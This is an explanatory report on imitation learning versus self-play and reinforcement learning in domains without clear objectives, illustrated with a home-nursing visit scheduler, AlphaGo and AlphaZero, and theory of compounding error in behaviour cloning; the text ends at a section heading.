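# Learning from expert demonstrations versus self-play in domains without clear objectives

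## What are the two methods, and when is an objective unclear?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a computer system to make a series of decisions. In imitation learning, the system learns to act as human experts did, using records of their work. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a score for the result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score higher. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system plays against copies of itself, or practises on tasks that a copy sets. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the successes of self-play. In games like these, the rules determine who has won. A hospital allocating beds or a committee allocating grants has no such rule for judging the result, though it usually has experienced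 people whose decisions a system could copy.

### A week of home visits

Suppose a community health service looks after 300 patients at home and has enough nurses for 40 visits a week. Every Monday a senior nurse decides which patients to visit. This kind of problem is common. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes SAHELI, a maternal and child health project that has a fixed number of service calls to share each week among thousands of beneficiaries, whose condition changes whether or not they get a call.

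The Monday decision illustrates most of the terms. The **state** is what the service knows that morning: diagnoses, days since discharge, the date of each patient's last visit, and what patients have reported by phone. The **action** is the list of 40 names. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action given the state. Many policies are partly random, so a policy is usually written as π(a | x), the probability that policy π chooses action a in state x. There are roughly 10⁵⁰ ways to pick 40 names from 300, so a practical policy would score each patient individually and take the top 40.

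A **reward** is a number attached to each decision, for instance minus one for every emergency admission that week. The **horizon** is the number of decisions in one run of the task, so it is 26 if the service plans weekly lists for half a year. Theorists judge a policy π by J(π), its expected total reward over the horizon. The total matters because this week's list changes next week's state. A patient the nurse passes over today may be sicker the following Monday.

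A **demonstration** is a record of the states an expert faced and the actions the expert took, without any rewards. Recording the nurse every Monday for half a year gives one demonstration of 26 state-action pairs.

### Copying the nurse

The simplest way to use such records is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. The service collects its old Monday lists and pairs each with the patient files as they stood that morning. Its engineers choose a family of policies, typically a neural network with adjustable weights. A training program then runs through the pairs and shifts the weights so that the nurse's actual choices become more probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the quantity to minimise as a logarithmic loss:

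loss(π) = Σ log(1 / π(a | x)), summed over every recorded pair (x, a).

If the network gave the nurse's choice a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident errors add the most. A cruder loss only counts mismatches between the policy's choices and the expert's. Minimising the log loss means finding the policy that makes the nurse's record most likely. Language models learn to predict text in the same way, with the next word as the action.

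*Lecture 7*, a set of course slides (Cevher, 2025), tabulates what each kind of imitation requires. Behaviour cloning needs only recorded demonstrations, with no reward, no expert on call, and no access to the environment (the world or simulator in which the policy acts).

Its weakness is that the records cover only the states that the nurse's own choices produced. If the clone keeps ranking a quiet man with heart failure forty-first and he goes seven weeks without a visit, his file will look like nothing in the training data, because the nurse would never have left him that long. The clone then has no example to follow. Theorists disagree about how quickly such errors multiply.

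Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In the first round, the nurse draws up the lists and a network learns from them, as in cloning. In the next round, the network draws up the lists, and the nurse writes down whom to visit in each resulting state, including the one involving the man with the strange file. The engineers add these answers to the earlier records, train the network on all of them, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the policy from whichever round does best on validation data.

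DAgger has an optional parameter, β, that sets the share of decisions the expert still controls while the system gathers data. Ross and colleagues included it because early policies make mistakes that lead to situations a better policy would never meet, and labeling those situations is wasted effort. In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 from then on. In a health service, β would also matter because setting it to 0 lets a half-trained network leave real patients without visits while the nurse only annotates its mistakes.

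The method also tires experts with constant queries, which makes their answers inaccurate or late, according to Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*. In some variants, the expert watches and takes over only when things look unsafe. In others, the system asks for help when a state is unfamiliar or risky, so the expert doesn't have to watch all the time.

### Learning by trial

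In reinforcement learning, a system learns from its own attempts. Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical overview. The learner observes the state and uses its policy to choose an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, and an algorithm uses that experience to adjust the policy. This loop repeats, often a very large number of times.

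Cloning and the policy gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, both adjust the network's weights using ∇ log π(a | x), the direction of change that makes action a more probable. Cloning adds up these changes over the expert's recorded actions, counting each equally. The policy gradient method adds them up over the learner's own actions and multiplies each by (G − b), where G is the total reward that followed the action and b is a baseline, roughly the total expected anyway. The reward thus replaces the nurse's judgement, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely.

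That leaves two jobs that cloning avoids: exploration and writing the reward. A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so a standard method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time, say one time in ten. On the Monday list, this would mean occasionally giving a visit to someone who seems not to need it instead of someone who does. Murphy notes that the user has to write the reward. Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from if it is zero after almost every action.

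In self-play, copies of the learner make up part of the environment, so the opponents improve as the learner does. Zhang and colleagues describe a general scheme in which the system keeps a population of policies and trains a new one against opponents drawn from that population. It then adds the new policy to the population, measures how the members perform against each other, and updates the rule for choosing opponents.

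The copy can also set tasks for the agent instead of playing a game against it. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) split one agent into two versions, Alice and Bob. Alice performs some actions and stops, and Bob must then undo or repeat them. Bob's reward is −γt_B, where t_B is the time Bob takes and γ is a scaling constant. Alice's reward is γ max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the time Alice takes, so it is positive only when Bob is slower. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, which gives Bob a series of tasks that get harder at about the right pace.

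Language models now train in a similar way. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a set-up in which a proposer writes a problem and a solver attempts it several times. The two may share weights. A program marks each attempt right or wrong by running code or checking a proof. The solver's reward is this mark. The proposer's reward is commonly one minus the solver's success rate, provided that the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

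In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, though people often use the term for any learning by trial. A system that practises on simulated patients is learning by trial but not by self-play, because the patients are not copies of the system and nobody is playing against it. *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care* (2024) uses simulated patients to train a policy for allocating scarce monitoring devices, with a new set of patients at the start of every training epoch. *Optimizing HIV Patient Engagement with Reinforcement Learning in Resource-Limited Settings* (2024) considers which patients should get a limited number of visits and calls, and again there is no second player. Learning by trial can also happen in the real world, as when a clinical trial shifts patients towards the treatment that seems to be working.

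*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of game-style search methods in other fields, found that "self-play" was used for several different things. The review reserves the term for cases in which another version of the policy both helps to produce the states and affects the reward. It uses "self-competition" for a system that only tries to beat its own earlier score. By that standard, it could attribute self-play to only one of the works it covered. The definition assumes a game with several players, so a task-setter like Alice fits it awkwardly, but the warning about loose usage still applies.

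The home-visit problem could be turned into self-play with some effort. One copy of the learner might invent difficult weeks, full of patients who all seem urgent, for another copy to handle. Somebody would still have to grade the second copy's lists, because a copy can provide an opponent or an exercise but not the standard for a good answer.

### Four ways an objective can be unclear

The Monday list lacks such a standard for several reasons, and they call for different treatment.

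Part of the objective is unwritten. The nurse may visit a widower because he sounded flat on the phone, which no policy document mentions. According to *Improving Patient Prioritization During Hospital-Homecare Transition*, nurses at American homecare agencies have no rigorously developed standards for identifying the patients who would benefit from early help. *Exploring home-based care nurses’ mindset for nursing practices* found that nurses relied on their own judgement where guidelines or clear procedures were missing. Nurses may be able to recognize a good list without being able to write a formula for it.

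The results also come late. The American study tracks hospital readmissions over a homecare episode of up to 60 days. A service that waited the full 60 days to score one Monday's list would draw up eight more in the meantime. As many as 68% of the readmissions happen in the first two weeks, but benefits such as keeping somebody out of a care home might take years to show.

When results do arrive, they are noisy. About 20% of American homecare patients go back into hospital during the episode of care, so a patient who stayed out after a visit might well have done so without it. If a visit cut the risk from 20% to 15%, 100 visited patients would have about five fewer admissions than 100 unvisited ones, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

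Finally, people disagree about what the visits are for. *More care out of hospital?*, a study of district nursing in England, reports that the officials who commission the service wanted nurses to anticipate problems and prevent unplanned admissions. One complained that nurses "do the dressing and go". In *The difference an end-of-life diagnosis makes*, an out-of-hours nurse said the priorities were avoiding admissions, end-of-life care and catheter problems, and admitted telling many other callers that nobody could come. Someone could rank those callers higher without making a factual error.

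Larger samples reduce noise, and delayed feedback is manageable if the service can wait for it. Careful study of what the experts do may reveal an unwritten objective. A dispute over the objective is a different kind of problem, because the parties could agree on every outcome and still disagree about which list was best. Real problems mix all four. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives scientific discovery as a hard case for self-play in language models, because feedback is rare and delayed, and the standards for judging a result may become clear only after many experiments.

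### What imitation takes for granted

Imitation seems to avoid these difficulties because it trains on actions and doesn't use a reward. Zare and colleagues note that experts can often demonstrate behaviour that they could not program. The nurse, for example, can provide a file of past lists without needing a theory of home visiting.

The objective still matters, though. In his slides, Cevher assumes that the expert's policy is optimal. Foster and colleagues drop that assumption, so their guarantee is weaker. They bound J(π*) − J(π̂), the gap between the expert π* and the imitator π̂ on a reward that the imitator never observes. A small gap means that the imitator is nearly as good as the nurse, however good the nurse is. If the nurse overlooks patients who never telephone, a faithful clone will overlook them too, and copying that mistake will lower its log loss.

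Cloning also averages out disagreements between experts without anyone noticing. Suppose two nurses take alternate Mondays, and for a certain kind of patient one always visits and the other never does. If the records don't show who was on duty, the policy with the lowest log loss gives such patients a 50% chance of a visit, which neither nurse thinks is right. And if nobody recorded the widower's flat voice in his file, the clone can't learn to respond to it by training on the files. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward behind an expert's choices, at least makes the assumed objective explicit.

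The service's choice between the two methods depends on five questions. Over 26 weeks, do a clone's small mistakes stay small, or does each one lead to more unusual files and worse mistakes? How many weeks of records, or of trials on patients, would each method need before its lists were any good? Can a system that learned from the nurses become better than they are? If the service writes down a reward, will increasing it help anyone? Can the finished policy work alongside nurses and patients, who have habits that no copy of the learner shares?

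## Why did self-play succeed in board games, and what did it depend on?

Go was long the hardest of the classic board games for computers. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). No program can search that many continuations. Chess programs could rely on hand-written rules for judging a position, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules that worked for Go, so programs had to learn from records of human games or from self-play. DeepMind used both in its first Go program, AlphaGo, and then dropped the human games.

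### From human games to none

AlphaGo began with behaviour cloning. Silver and colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. They then copied the network and improved the copy with the policy gradient method, playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero on every move before the end. The improved copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

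AlphaGo's second network, which estimated who was winning, learned poorly from human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorised the results of the games it had seen and did badly on new ones. The researchers fixed this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each. For suggesting moves when AlphaGo looked ahead, however, the network trained to imitate human players worked better than the stronger copy trained further through self-play, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves while reinforcement learning settles on one. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

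The next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and trained it for three days.

### How search and policy improve each other

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, an estimate of the final result between −1 and +1. Before every move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus that grows with p and shrinks each time a simulation tries the move, so the search favors moves with a high p at first and relies more on Q later. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates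 it, and the program updates Q for every move that led there.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1, but the search keeps finding better positions after B. By the end, 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations might have gone through B. The search then gives B a probability of about 0.63.

When the game is over, the rules supply the result z, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

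loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is the log loss of behaviour cloning, with the search in the place of the human expert. The network's probability for B therefore rises from 0.1 towards 0.63, the next search starts from better suggestions, and its recommendations improve in turn.

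The expert that AlphaGo Zero imitates is its own network with lookahead added. Lookahead raised the final network's Elo rating from 3,055, when it played its first choice of move without searching, to 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

### What the human games were worth

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. That score overstates the benefit of training without human data, because the new program also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately and found that its two main changes each added about 600 Elo points.

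A fairer comparison used a network of the same design trained on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. In Go, then, a system can be worse at predicting experts' moves and still play better. However, the human training games came from amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network trained on the best professionals' games would have played.

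A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced the strongest version. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds a move.

| Version | Human games in training | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
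| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. It also used hand-made features to describe the board, so we can't tell from Zero's 89–11 win how much the human games mattered and how much those features did. But Master beat professional players 60–0, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level. The evidence for a ceiling applies to imitation without later self-play.

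Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. They trained a separate copy of their program, AlphaZero, for each game. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained copies beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better lines of play to examine.

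### The minimax guarantee

There is also a mathematical reason why a system can get so far in these games without meeting anyone but itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(π, σ) be the first player's average result when that player uses policy π and the opponent uses σ. The opponent's average result is −u(π, σ). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, in any finite game of this kind,

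max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ).

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows π and picks the best reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff the opponent can hold the first player to. Both sides equal the same number, V, so there is an equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing alone. The first player's equilibrium policy earns at least V on average against every opponent.

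In a balanced game, V is zero. If one player could secure more than zero, the other could too by using the same policy, but their results must add up to zero. A player at equilibrium therefore does not lose on average to anybody, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium in which both players choose each option at random a third of the time. On average, that policy breaks even against a world champion, but also against somebody who always plays rock, because equilibrium play protects against losing without necessarily exploiting a weak opponent.

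Self-play tends towards equilibrium because a copy of the learner will find and exploit any weakness in its play. But a learner that trains only against its latest version may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Sound algorithms prevent this, for instance by averaging over past policies. AlphaGo's training against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself served a similar purpose. Bakhtin and colleagues note that, with enough computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game.

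Real programs only approximate perfect play. AlphaZero lost games to Elmo from both sides of the shogi board, whereas a perfect player in a game without luck or hidden information can always avoid losing from at least one side. Still, the theorem explains why human data was unnecessary, since a policy that is safe against every opponent is safe against people, whatever their habits. The guarantee does not hold in games that require cooperation.

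### What the games supplied

AlphaGo Zero's designers listed what they had given it and described the method as most directly suited to zero-sum games in which both players can see the full state of the game. The home-visit problem lacks most of what Go provided.

The program had exact rules, so it could compute the position after any move without error, and all 1,600 simulations per move relied on this. The health service knows some of its rules exactly, such as the limit of 40 visits, but it can't compute how a man with heart failure will be next Monday if nobody visits him. It would have to estimate this from the nurse's records, and its estimates would be weakest where a new policy differs most from the nurse's. A search that looks several weeks ahead would then base each uncertain estimate on the one before it.

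Every game also ended with a score. In Go this took some work, because the Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their territory. Silver and colleagues trained with a different rule that scores any final position, and used Chinese rules for the test matches. They could do this because Go players already agree on what winning means. A service could likewise score every week by emergency admissions, but people would still disagree about what its visits are for. The service's work also has no final position, because its 26-week horizon is only a planning convenience and the patients are still there after it ends.

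Self-play also depended on a large supply of games. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million, or about 19 a second. One health service completing two 26-week runs a year would need nearly 2.5 million years to match that. Before adopting a new version of the network, the designers required it to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, so that they would not promote a version that was just lucky. Even this check would take the health service 200 years. Each game took little computation, but generating all of AlphaZero's games took 5,000 specialised processors. The early games were also harmless. AlphaGo Zero could begin by placing stones at random, but a health service could not safely begin by visiting patients at random.

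Finally, the players' interests were opposed. A nurse and a patient want many of the same things, and an illness has no goals. If a second copy of the learner designed the difficult weeks and gained whatever the service lost, the minimax theorem would apply, but it would yield the policy with the best worst case. That policy might reserve visits for an unlikely series of disasters while patients with ordinary needs went without. V would not be zero either, because the two sides have different moves, and the guaranteed minimum result might be very low.

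### The case for learning from experience

The strongest advocates of learning by trial think its successes can extend well beyond games. David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation is running into limits. They accept that copying people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but write that "this approach in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. They say that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that this data does not contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs.

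Part of Silver and Sutton's argument is that a system trained on human reasoning inherits its mistakes. A system trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system whose reward is an expert's opinion of its plans is also limited, because it can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. If the senior nurse graded every list, a list better than the nurse's own might get a poor mark. Silver and Sutton would base rewards on measured consequences instead.

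Silver and Sutton's leading example outside games is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal human proofs and generated a hundred million more. It is a strong example of growth beyond the human data, but formal mathematics shares most of the conditions that Go provided. The rules are exact, the proof system gives a definite verdict, and each attempt takes few resources. They concede that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They expect the next generation of systems to do so by acting in the real world over long periods.

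Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this approach. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Its investor Sequoia writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company aims to make "first contact with superintelligence" through a system that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The funding reflects investors' expectations of the method rather than demonstrated results.

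### Where should the experience come from?

The same announcement describes an agent learning "in a world built to teach it". Sutton, Silver's co-author, has doubts about built worlds. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed describe what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent must therefore rely on rough approximations and keep correcting them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes the idea with an agent that is constrained, whatever its capacity, because it is part of its environment.

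Simulators have the same limit. Sutton said that "the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic," and gave the contents of other people's minds as an example of something nobody can simulate. AlphaGo did not have this problem because its designers knew exactly how the moves worked. The home-visit service does have it, since a simulated widower will sound flat on the phone only if somebody thought to program that.

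The interviewer objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied by asking how many engineers it took to build the simulators and repeatedly find and fix their differences from real roads. This is more a point about cost than a refutation, and a company may well pay for that work if the problem is valuable enough. Javed does see value in simulation, but wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience so that they can correct the errors themselves.

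Sutton's essay with Silver cites a 2019 system that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by planning with a learned model. Sutton also said that no one in the field had yet learned a model of the world and then planned with it, which is too strong, as he partly acknowledged. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself.

Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed had no objection to training a model on human data as long as it keeps learning afterwards. They object to systems that stop learning and to simulators that only people can correct. For the health service, however, an agent that learned its own simulator would have to do so from real patients, at a rate of 52 lists a year. Silver and Sutton similarly acknowledge that even a drug designed with AI needs real-world trials, which take time.

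## Do an imitator's small mistakes grow over a long task?

An imitator's mistakes can lead it into states that its demonstrations don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. Theorists call this compounding error. Since 2010, their answers about how fast it grows with the length of the task have ranged from not at all to exponentially, mostly because they make different assumptions.

### The worst case

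Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward is at most H. Suppose also that, in the states the expert visits, the imitator disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, the classic analysis by Ross and Bagnell (2010), shows that the imitator's loss can grow with the square of H.

A mistake costs at most the reward for that step and all later ones, because the clone may never return to familiar states. Mistakes at the start are therefore the most expensive. An average of ε over H steps adds up to εH, and all of that could fall on the first step. The clone would then go wrong at once with probability εH and forfeit up to H, so

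worst expected loss = εH × H = εH².

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 100, which is all the available reward. A clone that agrees with its expert 99% of the time in states the expert visits could, in principle, earn nothing.

Evenly spread mistakes do less damage. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the clone has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing all 100 steps without one. Even if the first mistake ended all further reward, the clone would earn about 63 on average.

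The quadratic growth doesn't require a disaster. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a system predicts a sequence, using the previous item to predict the next. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last output. In a sequence with two possible symbols, one error can make every later output wrong until a second error happens to reverse it. The expected number of mistakes is

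H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / 4ε + 1/2.

For the same ε and H, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with one when the system always sees the correct previous item. When ε is small, doubling the sequence length roughly quadruples the number of mistakes.

### When mistakes can be undone

DAgger, which collects the expert's choice of action in states that the learner has reached, has a better guarantee if mistakes are recoverable. Mistakes are recoverable if any single wrong action adds only a small amount to the total loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and that amount doesn't grow with the length of the task.

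The proof compares a series of mixed runs. In the first, the expert makes every decision. In the next, the learner makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest, and so on until the learner makes all H. Handing over one more decision changes the expected total only if the learner and expert disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up the H changes gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ uεH.

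If u is 3, the bound for ε = 0.01 and H = 100 falls from 100 to 3. If one mistake can ruin every later step, u is as large as H and the bound returns to εH². The error rate ε now measures how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner reaches. Cloning has no data from those states, so a low error on the expert's records doesn't guarantee a low ε.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A kart that falls off returns to the middle of the track. A human expert supplied the steering. More laps of demonstrations did not improve the clone, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after 15. Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

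In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the clone often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped from further back, so the records contained no example of getting unstuck. With DAgger, the learner got stuck during training, and the expert's answers for those states supplied the missing examples.

The effect was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner identifies each letter partly from its own guess at the previous one. Cloning identified 83.6% of characters correctly and DAgger 85.5%. The learner got most of its information from the image of the letter and only a little from its earlier guesses. Errors therefore compound more when the learner's actions have more influence on its later inputs.

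DAgger's guarantee also requires many rounds, roughly in proportion to uH. A lap of Super Tux Kart takes minutes, but a 26-week run of home visits takes half a year. Even the 15 rounds needed for the kart would take a health service seven and a half years.

### Cloning without the quadratic cost

In a 2024 analysis of behavior cloning with log loss, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the clone's total error often need not grow with the square of the task's length, even without asking the expert for more input. The older argument starts from an average error per step and allows the errors to occur where they do the most harm. Foster, Block and Misra instead looked at how closely the clone's whole run matches the expert's.

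The reasoning is simplest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose the engineers choose among a million possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and have records of 1,000 complete runs. The expert's policy matches every record perfectly, so minimising the log loss leaves only policies that also match every record. A policy that departs from the expert at some point in 5% of runs has practically no chance of matching all 1,000. Allowing for a million candidates, we can be 95% confident that any policy that matches all the records departs from the expert in fewer than 1.7% of new runs. In the remaining runs it acts exactly as the expert would and earns the same reward. The expected loss is therefore at most 1.7% of the total reward, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

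*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises the general bounds on an imitator's loss. The loss is at most about H log|Π| / n for a consistent expert and about H√(log|Π| / n) for an expert whose choices are partly random, where H is the task length, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. Both bounds grow in proportion to H, as the total reward does, so they stay constant as a share of the reward. The bound is higher for the partly random expert. With a million policies and 1,000 runs, it is roughly 12% of the total reward, and halving it would take four times as many runs.

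The result assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's, since otherwise the clone may be unable to fit the records. It also assumes that the set of candidates does not grow with the length of the task. A single network that makes the decision every week meets this second condition, but using a separate policy for each week violates it, because log|Π| then grows with H and the bound becomes quadratic in H again. The new bound is therefore compatible with an earlier proof that H²/n is the best possible rate when a policy is a table with its own entry for every state and step.

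Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and Beamrider, an Atari game. They lengthened the task in both and found little sign that the clone lost a larger share of the reward. They also proved that asking the expert for extra answers, as DAgger does, cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions, such as recoverability. Cloning's reputation for failing on long tasks is therefore too harsh, at least when the model can represent the expert's behavior.

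### When the model cannot represent the expert

The family of policies an imitator can learn often doesn't contain the expert's policy. The network might be too simple, or it might lack information that the expert used. Such a family is misspecified, and no amount of data will make its best member match the expert everywhere.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied the second case with simulated walking robots. The expert saw the robot's full physical state, but the learner saw only the three most recent camera images, which can hide parts of the body and show speed only indirectly. When the researchers lengthened the task from 50 steps to 450, the clone's shortfall rose strongly, even after they adjusted for the larger total reward, while DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth on similar tasks with a model that could represent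 the expert, so Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than having too few records.

The comparison is only suggestive, partly because Song and colleagues minimised squared error instead of the log loss and their learners had to interpret images. But there is also theoretical support. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, under misspecification, an imitator's error can exceed that of the best available policy by a factor proportional to H. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better. The paper leaves open whether methods that can question the expert could avoid this limit.

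Song and colleagues also worked out when missing information does lasting harm. In their model, each observation has a probability δ of being misleading. If the world changes predictably, a learner with a long enough memory can combine successive observations to infer the true state. An ideal imitator then falls short of the expert by around a fraction δ of the total reward, however long the task lasts. If the state changes at random, old observations soon stop being useful, so a longer memory doesn't help. The chance that the imitator departs from the expert at some point can then grow in proportion to δ times the length of the task.

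Their experiments followed the same pattern. When the dynamics were predictable, DAgger outperformed reinforcement learning from the same images and trained faster. When the researchers added random noise to the robots' movements, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap and overtook DAgger at higher noise levels. A reinforcement learner can look for the best policy given what it sees, because it isn't trying to reproduce decisions based on facts it cannot see.

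### Continuous actions

The results so far mostly concern discrete actions, such as a move in chess or a name on a list. The worst case is much worse for continuous actions, such as setting a robot's joint angle or steering a car. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control.

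The system in the main example is stable with or without the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance fades. The expert's policy is also smooth and deterministic. Yet a smooth imitator's loss can grow at least in proportion to 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that multiplies the initial error by about 130. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2^H. The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's records, including offline RL.

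Foster and colleagues' argument doesn't carry over to tasks like steering, because it relies on the clone matching the expert exactly in most runs. A clone can learn to choose the same chess move as its expert, but it will almost never steer by exactly the same angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the clone's typical error shrinks towards zero with more data, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero.

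A simplified version of their problem shows how tiny errors can then grow. Let x be the distance from the expert's path and u the correction that the policy applies. At each step,

next x = ξρx + u,

where ρ is slightly more than 1 and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert never leaves the path, so x is always zero in the demonstrations and the learner can't tell which sign is right. Near the path, any smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx for some number k. If ξ is +1, the error at each step is multiplied by ρ + k, and if ξ is −1, its size is multiplied by the difference between ρ and k. With ρ = 1.05, choosing k = −1.05 removes the error completely in the first case but more than doubles it in the second. Choosing k = 0 gives a factor of 1.05 in both cases, and no choice does better against both.

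In the full proof, doing nothing would be safe because the system is stable. But the demonstrations contain corrections in another direction, and any smooth policy that reproduces them destabilises one of two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues ran this example as an experiment. During training, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its performance in use got worse. Purely random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy, because their errors didn't build up.

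One possible way to avoid the problem is to divide continuous actions into a limited number of bins and clone the binned actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* develops this approach and tries to control the rounding error. However, Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding errors can also compound exponentially.

These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The theorem shows that clean expert records can't rule out exponential growth, but not how often it happens in robots.

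### Varied data and committing to several actions

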